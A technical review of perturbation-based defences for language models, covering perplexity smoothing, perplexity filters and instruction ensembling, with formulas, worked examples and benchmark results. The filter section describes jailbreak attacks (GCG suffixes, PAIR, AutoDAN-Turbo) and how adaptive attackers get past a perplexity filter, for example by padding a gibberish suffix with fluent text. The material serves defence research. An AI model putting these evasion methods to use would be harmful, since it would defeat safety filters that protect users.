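# Perturbation-Based Defences for Instruction-Following Language Models: Perplexity Smoothing, Instruction Ensembling and Their Accuracy Cost

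## Damaged and hostile instructions, and how a defence is scored

Small changes to a prompt can change a large language model's answer a good deal. Perturbation-based defences try to limit this by altering the prompt while leaving the model's weights alone. Some rewrite a damaged prompt towards ordinary prose. Others run several versions of the prompt and take a vote, or edit many copies at random and compare the answers. Researchers have proposed these defences both for instructions with typos or ill-chosen words, which lower a model's accuracy, and for prompts written to get an answer the model's developers trained it to refuse. In both cases, the edits may damage prompts that had nothing wrong with them.

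### One instruction, many samples

A prompt for a routine task usually combines an instruction, which is the fixed text that sets the task, with a sample, which is the single item the model applies it to. A company that sorts film reviews by sentiment writes one instruction, asking for the word "positive" or "negative", and attaches it to each review. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues define an instruction template as a string with gaps for the samples.

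A typo in one review can spoil at most the answer to that review, whereas a typo in the instruction travels with all of them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, an early benchmark of damaged instructions, put the point formally. Write P for the instruction, x for a sample, y for its correct answer and [P, x] for the two joined together. An attack on the instruction looks for a change δ, from a set C of permitted changes, that achieves

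max over δ in C of Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y )

Here f is the model, L is the loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse), and the sum runs over every sample in the dataset. The same δ applies to every sample, which in the benchmark's sentiment task means 872 sentences. It usually does not spoil every answer, but it puts all of them at risk.

### Malformed instructions and jailbreaks

Such damage may be accidental, but researchers produce it with programs so they can study it in quantity. Two of these programs recur in work on instructions. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes or substitutes letters within words. TextFooler replaces whole words with near neighbours in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together. Both were designed to alter samples, and PromptRobust later applied them to instructions. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed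 Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) also applies them to instructions and gives this example.

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Clean | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| DeepWordBug | Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| TextFooler | Estimating the emotion of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |

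A person could follow any of the three damaged instructions, but word swaps can do more damage than this. In another example from Agrawal and colleagues, "condemns" replaces "sentences", apparently because the word was taken in its legal sense, and it is arguable whether the instruction still conveys the task.

The procedure in that study searches for harmful edits rather than making them at random. It tries permitted edits of the current instruction, keeps the one that lowers the model's accuracy most, and repeats from there until it has used a fixed number of queries. It is not allowed to change the class labels ("positive", "negative") or stop words such as "the". The result is closer to the worst typo than to a typical one, so accuracy losses measured this way probably overstate what an ordinary careless user would see.

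A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model give an answer that it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting the request as fiction or by attaching text that an automatic search has found to weaken the refusal. The prompt need not contain any misspellings, and the harm can come from the model following it correctly. PromptRobust makes the same distinction between damaged instructions and jailbreaks. Its prompts imitate mistakes that a user might plausibly make and are not meant to draw out harmful output.

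Someone who mistypes an instruction wants the defence to work, but someone who writes a jailbreak wants it to fail, and can study the defence and rewrite the prompt to get round it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. A good score on a fixed list of prompts is therefore much weaker evidence that a defence works against jailbreaks than that it works against typos.

### Perplexity and smoothing

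Some of these defences need a way to tell damaged text from sound text without seeing the original. The usual choice is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Such a model assigns each token (a word or a piece of one) a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens w₁ … w_N,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose that four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is 0.01 to the power −1/4, or about 3.2, as if the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens at each step. Now let a typo cut the last probability from 0.2 to 0.0002. The product falls to 0.00001 and the perplexity rises to about 17.8.

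Low perplexity indicates only that text is fluent. A fluent instruction can still specify the wrong task, so a defence that rewrites text to lower its perplexity does not necessarily make the instruction correct. Attack research also uses perplexity. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) divide the perplexity of each altered prompt by that of its original and keep only the 20% with the highest ratios, to discard trivial alterations.

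Smoothing comes from image classification, where a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made many copies of an image, added random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classified them all and returned the most frequent class, without trying to detect the change. If the leading class has probability at least p_A under the noise and every other class at most p_B, then no change to the image shorter than R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and length is Euclidean distance. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers accuracy. Gaussian noise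 can't be added to words, so the versions for language edit characters or words at random instead. Agrawal and colleagues name this work as the inspiration for perplexity smoothing, although that method searches for more fluent wording and takes no vote over noisy copies.

### The measures

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on prompts that nobody has damaged or attacked. The accuracy cost of a defence is the clean accuracy of the undefended model minus that of the defended model, in percentage points. If a model scores 80% without the defence and 77% with it, the accuracy cost is 3 points.

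For protection against damaged instructions the common measure is the performance drop rate, or PDR, which PromptRobust introduced. Applied to a defence, and with that defence switched on in both terms, it is

PDR = 1 − (accuracy with the perturbed instruction) / (accuracy with the clean instruction)

A model that scores 80% on the clean instruction and 70% on the perturbed one has a PDR of 1 − 70/80 = 0.125, so it lost an eighth of its accuracy. A PDR of zero means no loss, and a negative PDR means the model did better on the damaged instruction than on the original, which does happen. Dividing by the clean accuracy adjusts for the very different baselines of models and tasks, since a 10-point drop matters less from 90% than from 30%.

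However, PDR does not show the loss of clean accuracy a defence causes, because it divides by the defended model's own clean accuracy. Suppose a defence lowers the same model's clean accuracy from 80% to 40% and its accuracy on the perturbed instruction from 70% to 38%. PDR falls from 0.125 to 0.05, which looks like an improvement, even though the model now does much worse on both clean and perturbed instructions. Anyone judging a defence therefore needs both its PDR and its clean accuracy.

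Jailbreak defences are scored by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that obtain the forbidden answer. Thirty successes in 200 attempts give an ASR of 15%. Definitions of success vary, however. Zheng and colleagues use the same fraction, but in their question-answering tests an attack succeeds when the correct answer disappears from the output. Their best attack reaches 65% against GPT-4o on biomedical questions, but this figure measures lost accuracy, not refusals. It is also based on the most disturbing fifth of the altered prompts.

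Finally, spread is the best accuracy minus the worst over a set of prompt formats that differ in details such as separators and capitalisation. A model with 82% accuracy under its best format and 71% under its worst has a spread of 11 points. The spread depends on how many formats the tester tries, because adding a format can widen it but never narrow it.

### How much typos cost

PromptRobust gave the first broad estimate, from 4,788 perturbed instructions over 13 datasets. TextFooler produced an average PDR of 0.31 and DeepWordBug 0.17. The standard deviations were as large as the averages or larger (0.33 and 0.26), so accuracy on a given instruction might fall by almost nothing or by most of its value. Models differed just as widely, with an average PDR across all attacks of 0.69 for Vicuna-13B (an open model of the time), 0.18 for ChatGPT and 0.08 for GPT-4. But GPT-4 had an easier test.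 Running the search against it cost too much, so it was tested on instructions damaged to mislead ChatGPT, and such instructions are generally much less effective against other models.

All of those models are now obsolete. The measurements from 2026 cover much stronger ones, but the damage is mostly in the question or anywhere in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about damaged instructions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos, extra spaces, split words and similar changes. The worst of these alterations lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, by 9.3. Open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points, so the commercial systems had no clear advantage. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's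 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about 2%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report larger losses in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They put a typo in 10% of the words in questions from four reasoning benchmarks. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when the typos were neighbouring keys and to 85.8% when they were transposed letters. With reasoning set to high, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8% respectively. This result is surprising, and it rests on 100 questions per benchmark. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly steadier, reducing the average drop from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The two studies give little reason to expect that reasoning will remove the problem, and they leave open whether it makes the problem worse.

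Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy from a single wrong letter to tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a typo breaks it into rare fragments. In the open models whose internals they could inspect, these fragments drew a disproportionate share of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input against each other. Inserting fillers such as "um" lengthens the prompt without breaking any words. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with transposed letters. Part of this last drop does not reflect a failure by the model, because the typos also fell on digits, and changing a number in a problem may well change the right answer. Across four open models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a transposition hit a numeral, against 33% otherwise.

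Milder tests produce smaller losses. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which used French inputs, keyboard typos at the highest intensity lowered six models' scores by between 0.89 and 4.02 points. A model's clean accuracy poorly predicts how much it loses. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models at identifying what the user of a dialogue system wants. The model with the highest clean accuracy, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as much to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

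### How much rewording costs

An instruction can also be free of errors but worded in a way that works poorly. Mizrahi and colleagues showed this for an earlier generation of models by testing 20 of them on 39 tasks with thousands of paraphrased instructions. On one task, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best of four models under one paraphrase and the worst under another.

The closest match on current models is *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which held 100 short tasks fixed and changed only the sentence that set the length of the answer. Eleven models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, complied 49.5% of the time when told to answer "using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time when told to avoid any number of words other than N. That is a PDR of 0.42, larger than the 2023 TextFooler average, even though the instructions contained no typos. Negative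 phrasing does not fully explain the drop, since a double negative ("Do not fail to answer…") did as well as the plain form. In a related comparison on nine models, a purely affirmative sentence that put the number at the end lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%. Exact word counts are hard for these models even when the instruction is plainly worded, and tasks with more room for error should show a smaller drop. On six models, when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the same kind of "avoid" wording lowered compliance by 8.8 points.

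Free paraphrase seems to lower scores less. In Brittlebench, rewording the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's fell by 5.7. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and text from a language model may be easier for other language models than human-written text.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, apply a stricter standard, giving a model credit only if it passes every version of a prompt. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, 90.4% when it also had to pass three rephrasings, and 78.4% over ten versions, some of which altered the task or added a further demand. The fall to 90.4% shows that the model fails on different prompts under different wordings, but it is compatible with no loss of average accuracy. If four versions each had a 95.9% pass rate and their failures were independent,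 all four would pass together only about 85% of the time.

Much of this sensitivity may also come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared rigid answer matching with a language model acting as judge, across 12 prompt templates. Rigid matching penalises correct answers given in an unexpected form, and some templates produce such answers more often than others. When the judge replaced rigid matching, the correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.31 to 0.92. This is a serious objection to older classification results, where a program looked for one exact label. It also applies in part to the word-count results, because the checker counted all visible text, including headings. Still, a user whose software expects exactly eight words, or exactly the label "positive", faces the same rigid matching as the benchmark, so the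 loss is real for that user.

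## Rewriting an instruction to lower its perplexity

Perplexity smoothing is meant to repair a damaged instruction before it reaches the model. It swaps the instruction's words one at a time and keeps the swaps that make the instruction most fluent, on the assumption that a fluent instruction is usually intact. Agrawal and colleagues built it as one of several methods to compare, and in their tests it made the losses from damaged instructions slightly worse. They don't explain why, but the procedure and other research on prompt perplexity suggest a few possible reasons, all of them inferences.

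### The procedure

The repair uses two small models, neither of which carries out the task. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, measures perplexity. DistilRoBERTa, a masked language model, supplies replacement words by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides of them.

1. Set aside the stop words and the class labels, which the method never changes.
2. Delete each remaining word in turn, measure how the instruction's perplexity changes, and rank the words by that change.
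3. Hide the top-ranked word and take k candidates for the gap from the masked model.
4. Measure the perplexity of each resulting variant and keep the β variants that score lowest.
5. Hide the next word on the list in every variant kept, and repeat until n words have had their turn.

Agrawal and colleagues set n to 10 and both k and β to 5. The first word gives 5 variants, and all of them survive because β equals k. Each later word gives 5 × 5 = 25 variants, of which 5 survive. GPT-2 therefore scores at most

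k + (n − 1) · β · k = 5 + 9 · 25 = 230

variants, plus the original and one shortened version per word for the ranking. This is cheap, because the instruction needs cleaning only once for a whole dataset. The sentiment test in the study has about 1,800 samples, and one cleaned instruction serves them all. A bad replacement also reaches all 1,800.

Step 2 ranks words by "a function of the change" in perplexity, but Agrawal and colleagues do not specify the function. If it ranks words by how much deleting them lowers perplexity, typos should come first, since deleting a typo makes the text more fluent. If it ranks them by the size of the change in either direction, a correct word that holds the sentence together could outrank a typo, because deleting that word raises perplexity sharply.

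### A misspelt instruction, worked by hand

DeepWordBug changed the sentiment instruction to "Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as 'positive' or 'negative':". Excluding the stop words and the two labels leaves five words: "Evaluane", "sentiment", "given", "text" and "clahsify". The perplexities and candidate words below are invented to show how the method works.

Suppose GPT-2 gives the whole instruction a perplexity of 150. Deleting "clahsify" lowers it to 90 and deleting "Evaluane" lowers it to 110, while deleting any of the other three words raises it a little, so the search replaces "clahsify" first. DistilRoBERTa fills the gap with "classify", "mark", "rate", "describe" and "label", and the search keeps all five variants. It then masks "Evaluane" in each variant and gets suggestions such as "Evaluate", "Read", "Consider" and "Describe". GPT-2 scores the 25 combinations,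 and the search keeps the five with the lowest perplexity for the next step.

Both typos are now gone, but the search has a budget of ten words and only five were eligible, so it continues to "sentiment", "text" and "given", which were already correct. By the end, GPT-2 has scored 5 + 4 · 25 = 105 variants, and the selected instruction could be "Read the rest of the following text and mark it as 'positive' or 'negative':". This is good English, but it no longer contains the word "sentiment". A capable model might still guess the task from the labels.

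This instruction is not unusually short for the study. Even the longest of the 18 instructions, which cast the model as a grammar checker or a language expert, have only about a dozen eligible words, so a budget of ten covers most or all of the words that set the task.

How much harm this does depends on whether the original word stays among the candidates. Agrawal and colleagues do not say, and the README in their code release gives only installation and run commands. If the original stays, the method keeps a sound word unless another candidate makes the text more fluent. Otherwise, it replaces every word it reaches, even when all five candidates make the text less fluent, unless DistilRoBERTa suggests the same word again.

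Some indirect evidence suggests that rewriting often leaves undamaged words in place. Agrawal and colleagues report that none of their methods substantially changes an undamaged instruction, and that average clean accuracy fell by less than a point with perplexity smoothing. In an undamaged sentence, a masked model can often recover the hidden word or find a near equivalent.

A damaged sentence gives DistilRoBERTa much less context for predicting a hidden word. The instruction in which "condemns" replaced "sentences" begins "Specifies if the made coupling of condemns exposure entailment". When the search hides "condemns", the model sees "the made coupling of" on one side and "exposure entailment" on the other, so it is unlikely to predict "sentences". This may be why the method leaves clean instructions almost unchanged but still harms damaged ones.

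Masking the word also removes its spelling, which is the best available clue to what the writer meant. "Clahsify" is one letter away from "classify", and a spelling checker would use that similarity. The masked model doesn't receive the typo as input, so it has no spelling evidence for choosing "classify" over "mark" or "describe".

### Does low perplexity predict accuracy?

Damaging an instruction usually raises its perplexity, and typos raise it sharply. Perplexity smoothing relies on the stronger assumption that, among several wordings of an instruction, the one with the lowest perplexity will work best, or at least well.

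The main support for that claim comes from Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They reasoned that a model handles a prompt better when its training data contained many similar phrases, and they used perplexity as a stand-in for this. For each of nine tasks, they expanded 4 to 13 hand-written prompts to roughly 100 or more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and then translating them into other languages and back. They measured the perplexity of each prompt combined with the task input, averaged it over 1,000 inputs, and compared it with the results of four models.

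On most tasks, lower perplexity went with better results. The link was strongest in sorting news articles by topic, where the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 for OPT 175B, Meta's largest OPT model. But the same model's correlation was only −0.04 on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. On IMDB film reviews it was 0.14, so prompts with higher perplexity did slightly better. Agrawal and colleagues tested smoothing on CoLA and another set of film reviews, the kinds of task where Gonen and colleagues found the weakest support for this link.

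Gonen and colleagues also used the finding to build a selection method, SPELL, which ranks a pool of prompts by perplexity and keeps the lowest few. The three lowest-perplexity prompts beat the hand-written ones by an average of 1.8 points on OPT 175B and 2.3 points on Bloom, another large open model. Scores on individual tasks changed much more. With Bloom, SPELL gained 10 points on one news dataset and lost 12.5 on another.

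All of those prompts were readable descriptions of the task, and Gonen and colleagues limit their claim to prompts of that kind. The five CoLA prompts with the highest perplexity, all between 24.9 and 25.8, include "Is this example correct English usage?", which is clear and grammatical. The study therefore compares only sound prompts and provides no evidence about what happens when a program lowers the perplexity of a broken one.

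They also compared the ten lowest-perplexity prompts for OPT 175B and for Bloom. The two lists shared 7.1 prompts on average across the classification tasks, while the lists of the ten most accurate prompts shared only 3.1. This suggests that prompts fluent for one language model are usually fluent for another, but that accuracy carries over much less well. GPT-2 may therefore be adequate for estimating how fluent a prompt is for a larger model, though the larger model's accuracy also depends on much else.

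A more tightly controlled test went against the claim. For *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) wrote 550 prompts by hand, in parallel sets that varied one feature at a time, such as tense, mood, voice or choice of synonym. They tested the prompts on five models and six datasets and measured perplexity in much the same way as Gonen and colleagues. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy had no consistent sign. On CommitmentBank, a small test of textual inference, it was −0.59 for OPT 30B and 0.46 for LLaMA 30B. On SST-2, the sentiment dataset that Agrawal and colleagues also used, it was positive for four of the five models and about zero for the fifth.

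Rare words sometimes did better than common ones. OPT-IML 30B, a version of OPT trained to follow instructions, classified IMDB reviews with 88.8% accuracy when the prompt used the word "review", 92.9% with "appraisal" and 93.1% with "commentary", even though its training instructions had mostly used "review". Small grammatical words also mattered. Changing "must" to "might" in the same prompts lowered OPT 30B's average accuracy on SST-2 from 82.9% to 66.0%. A method that swaps words to make a prompt more fluent will cause changes of this size without showing whether they raise or lower accuracy.

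The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. The prompts in Gonen and colleagues differed in content as well as wording. "What is this piece of news regarding?" gave 40.9% accuracy, while "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" gave 71.2%, but the second prompt also specifies the expected answer more exactly. When Leidinger and colleagues held the content fixed, the link between perplexity and accuracy disappeared. Lower perplexity in the first study may therefore have reflected a clearer description of the task. If so, smoothing does not benefit from the link, because it can make an instruction more fluent while making the task less clear.

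Both studies used models that are now obsolete. More recent work doesn't repeat the comparison, but it suggests that precision is the better goal. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variants, again found that minor changes of wording can cause disproportionate swings in performance. Its remedy is a program that rewrites prompts by adding constraints and subject-specific details. On code generation, the program cut the variance in performance by 40.7% without lowering the average.

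### How a fluent wrong word passes

Perplexity weights every token equally, so a word that defines the task counts no more than any other word with the same number of tokens. Suppose a 20-token instruction begins "Evaluate the sentiment", and GPT-2 gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.001 at that point and "quality" a probability of 0.02. Swapping in "quality" multiplies the probability of the text by 20. If the swap also lowers the probability of the later label "positive" from 0.2 to 0.05, that divides the probability of the text by 4. The text is then 5 times as probable as before, and its perplexity falls by about 8% (a factor of 5^(−1/20)). The search therefore keeps "quality", although the instruction now describes a different task.

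In this example, the mistake did raise the perplexity of the labels, but the rest of the instruction outweighed this. In other cases the labels may give almost no sign of a mistake. Several CoLA instructions ask whether a sentence is "grammatically correct", and "factually correct" is equally good English and fits the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" just as well. The same is true of damage from word swaps. TextFooler changed "sentiment" to "emotion" in the sentiment instruction, and a perplexity score gives little reason to change it back.

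Specific words also raise perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored a few generated texts with the open model OLMo2-13B. A text full of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest. A word that is new to a text always raises its perplexity, and the effect is largest in short sentences, where there is little context to predict the word from. The texts scored were written by a model and were not instructions. But instructions are short, and terms like "sentiment" or "entailment" tend to appear in them only once, with little context to predict them. A search for low perplexity would probably replace such terms with blander ones.

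The score is also an imprecise guide to any single swap, because changing one word alters the probability of every word after it. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) examined this with pairs of sentences that differ only in a few key words. It summed the changes in token perplexity at the key words and divided by the total change. If a model gave the correct sentence lower perplexity for the expected reason, the key words should account for nearly all of the difference. In experiments on several open models, the key words influenced the result but never fully explained it. When smoothing selects one variant over another, part of the difference in score may therefore come from words that nobody changed.

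These weaknesses grow with the size of the search. Choosing the variant with the lowest perplexity out of 230 selects for errors in the measure as well as for real improvements, and the procedure does not check whether the chosen variant keeps the meaning of the original instruction.

### Lowering perplexity while holding the meaning

Such a check is possible. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, describe a method called MonoPara that also aims for low perplexity but writes a new prompt from beginning to end, with two models choosing each token together. A paraphrase model has the original prompt in front of it and the request to reword it. The target model, which will later carry out the task, has only the new text written so far. After an opening token from the paraphrase model alone, each next token is the one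 that maximises

α · log P_target(token | new text so far) + (1 − α) · log P_paraphrase(token | request, original, new text so far)

Raising the weight α favours text with lower perplexity under the target model, but increases the risk of drifting from the original meaning. Perplexity smoothing has no counterpart to the paraphrase term. DistilRoBERTa fills each gap based on the words around it, but no part of the method uses the original instruction as a whole.

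Liu and colleagues compared MonoPara with SPELL and with plain paraphrasing, using Mistral 7B in both roles. The results on CoLA were as follows.

| Prompts | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 61.8% |
| Chosen for low perplexity (SPELL) | 8.2 | 43.4% |
| Plain paraphrase | 78.0 | 39.5% |
| MonoPara | 14.9 | 64.0% |

SPELL nearly halved the perplexity but lowered accuracy by 18 points. MonoPara barely changed the perplexity and raised accuracy by 2 points, which is within the variation between prompts. With another model, Starling 7B, MonoPara reached a perplexity of 8.6 on the same task and raised accuracy from 55.2% to 69.6%, so low perplexity was not harmful in itself. On DBpedia, a topic classification test, Mistral's accuracy was about 71% with both the original prompts (perplexity 8.1) and SPELL's (perplexity 25.4). SPELL's prompts could be less fluent than the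 originals because it chose them from a pool that Gonen and colleagues had built for other models. These figures give little reason to think that perplexity determined accuracy.

Liu and colleagues report that MonoPara also helps with perturbed instructions. Their tests used different models and tasks from those of Agrawal and colleagues, so the results do not show that the paraphrase term alone explains the different outcomes. But they suggest that lowering perplexity can be safe when something else preserves the instruction's meaning.

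### The perplexity filter

A simpler defence is a perplexity filter, which rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold and passes the rest on unchanged. Because it rewrites nothing, it can't introduce a wrong word, but it can still refuse a harmless prompt or let a harmful one through.

The filter is a defence against jailbreaks, in particular GCG, which automatically searches for a suffix that makes the model comply with a forbidden request. These suffixes are mostly gibberish. PAIR has one language model write and revise readable prompts until the target model complies, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several readable strategies. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter against all three attacks and measured accuracy on a benchmark of 541 harmless prompts with checkable requirements, such as writing only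 in lower case. Each cell gives the percentage without the filter and then with it.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Accuracy on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95.2 → 0 | 98 → 96 | 80 → 80 | 38.1 → 37.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.4 → 0 | 12 → 12 | 31 → 31 | 36.6 → 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 → 0 | 32 → 32 | 60 → 60 | 61.6 → 61.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | not tested | 56 → 42 | 64 → 64 | 63.2 → 62.5 |

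The filter stopped every GCG prompt and almost none of the readable ones. Lin and colleagues explain that it exploits the gibberish suffixes, a weakness specific to GCG. The PAIR percentages are all even, which suggests that there were 50 prompts. If so, the drop from 98% to 96% on Vicuna is a single prompt. The larger drop on GPT-3.5-turbo has no obvious explanation. Other defences in the same test stopped more of the readable prompts, though some reduced accuracy much more.

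The filter by itself lowered accuracy by between 0.4 and 0.7 points, or about two to four prompts out of 541. The benchmark consists of tidy English requests, so the drop could well be larger for people whose ordinary prompts contain code, unusual names or many typos.

When Lin and colleagues let PAIR revise its prompts against the defended model, its success rate on Vicuna returned to 98%, the same as with no defence, and on GPT-3.5-turbo it rose from 42% to 46%. They do not report a version of GCG adapted to the filter. An attacker could presumably make the suffix search penalise high perplexity, so the zeros in the table apply to attackers who ignore the filter.

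The filter does well against GCG because it only has to separate gibberish from English, and the two differ enormously in perplexity. Smoothing has to choose between wordings that are all more or less fluent, and small differences in perplexity are a poor guide to accuracy. For the same reason, a filter is of little use against an ordinary typo. If a typo makes one token a thousand times less probable in a 20-token instruction, perplexity rises by a factor of 1000 to the power 1/20, or about 1.4. Good instructions differ from one another by more than that, so a threshold low enough to catch the typo would also reject many of them, and the person who made the typo would get a refusal instead of an answer.

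Attackers can also exploit averaging by adding fluent text to hide a suspicious suffix. Suppose a 15-token request has a perplexity of 10 and a 20-token suffix has one of 5,000. Together they score about 350, which stands out. If the attacker replaces the request with 200 tokens of equally fluent text, the total falls to about 18, which looks like ordinary prose. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu, Mitra and colleagues check individual tokens and take their neighbours into account, so that fluent text elsewhere in the prompt should no longer hide the suffix. A jailbreak written in readable text has no high-perplexity tokens for this method to detect.

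## Voting over several versions of an instruction

Perplexity smoothing uses a single rewritten instruction, whereas instruction ensembling produces several versions, runs each sample under all of them and returns the most common answer. A faulty version doesn't change the result as long as most of the others give the right answer. Voting helps less when the versions fail on the same samples.

### The procedure

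In the method that Agrawal and colleagues tested, the model that carries out the task also writes the versions.

1. Give the model the instruction, which may be damaged, and ask it to return the undamaged text. The request lists words that the model must not change and includes three damaged instructions with their originals as examples.
2. Sample five replies at temperature 1. Temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likeliest token, so all five replies would be the same.
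3. Attach each of the five versions to the sample and have the model label it, five times in all.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

Write P₁ … Pₙ for the versions, x for the sample and f([Pᵢ, x]) for the label the model gives under version i. The answer is then

ŷ(x) = argmax over c of Σᵢ 1[ f([Pᵢ, x]) = c ]

where c runs over the possible labels and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Agrawal and colleagues used five versions because their tasks all have two labels, and an odd number of votes on two labels cannot tie.

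The versions are attempted repairs of one text, so they vary less than free paraphrases. The example below uses an instruction in which TextFooler changed "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Estimating the emotion", and a review that calls a film "disturbing and brilliant". The repairs and labels are invented.

| Start of the version | Label |
|---|---|
| Estimate the emotion of the given text | negative |
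| Evaluate the emotion of the given text | negative |
| Identify the emotion of the given text | positive |
| Evaluate the sentiment of the given text | positive |
| Determine the sentiment of the given text | positive |

The correct answer, "positive", wins by three votes to two. If one of the last two versions had also kept "emotion" and produced "negative", that answer would have won. All five versions come from the same damaged text, so they can all inherit the same mistake.

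The model writes the versions once per instruction, but it labels every sample five times. For QNLI, one of the datasets in the study, the model must decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. QNLI has about 5,500 samples, so the ensemble needs about 27,500 runs. Running the versions one at a time and stopping when three agree can save some runs, because the remaining votes can't change the result.

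### What independent votes would achieve

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each right more than half the time, is more reliable than any one of them. If five versions are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the vote is right with probability

Σ C(5, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 3, 4, 5

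where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of five. For p = 0.8 the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.942. Voting would raise accuracy from 80% to 94%.

The same formula gives 68% for p = 0.6 and 32% for p = 0.4. Voting therefore strengthens whatever tendency the versions have, including a tendency to be wrong. This matters because a model with 80% accuracy gets some samples right under almost any wording and others wrong under almost any wording, rather than having an 80% chance on each.

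Suppose that every version is right on 74% of the samples, every version is wrong on 16%, and each version has an independent 60% chance of being right on the remaining 10%. A single version then scores 74 + 6 = 80%. A majority vote over five versions raises the score on the uncertain samples from 60% to 68%, so the total rises to 80.8%, a gain of 0.8 points, compared with 14 points if all errors were independent.

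Even a very large number of versions would raise the score only a little, to 84%, because the vote would be right on all the uncertain samples but still wrong on the 16%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general form of this limit. If a shared influence pushes the voters' accuracy below one half in some cases, the vote converges on the wrong answer in those cases as voters are added. If accuracy never falls that low, the influence only slows convergence on the correct answer.

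### Why the versions make the same mistakes

The usual measure of shared error is the correlation ρ between whether one version is right and whether another is, taken over all samples. If every pair of versions has the same correlation, the proportion of right votes varies as much as it would with

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent voters. In the example above ρ is 0.85, so five versions are worth about 1.1 independent votes. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. At a correlation of only 0.1, as *Odds Law* points out, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

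This number describes how much the vote varies, and converting it to an accuracy requires a further assumption. Zhang (2026) assumes in *Unanimously Bullish* that the chance of a right answer varies from case to case according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over values from 0 to 1. For five voters with an average accuracy of 80%, that assumption gives the following results.

| Correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the vote |
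|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 87.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 82.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 80.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% |

Most of the benefit has gone by the time the correlation reaches 0.5.

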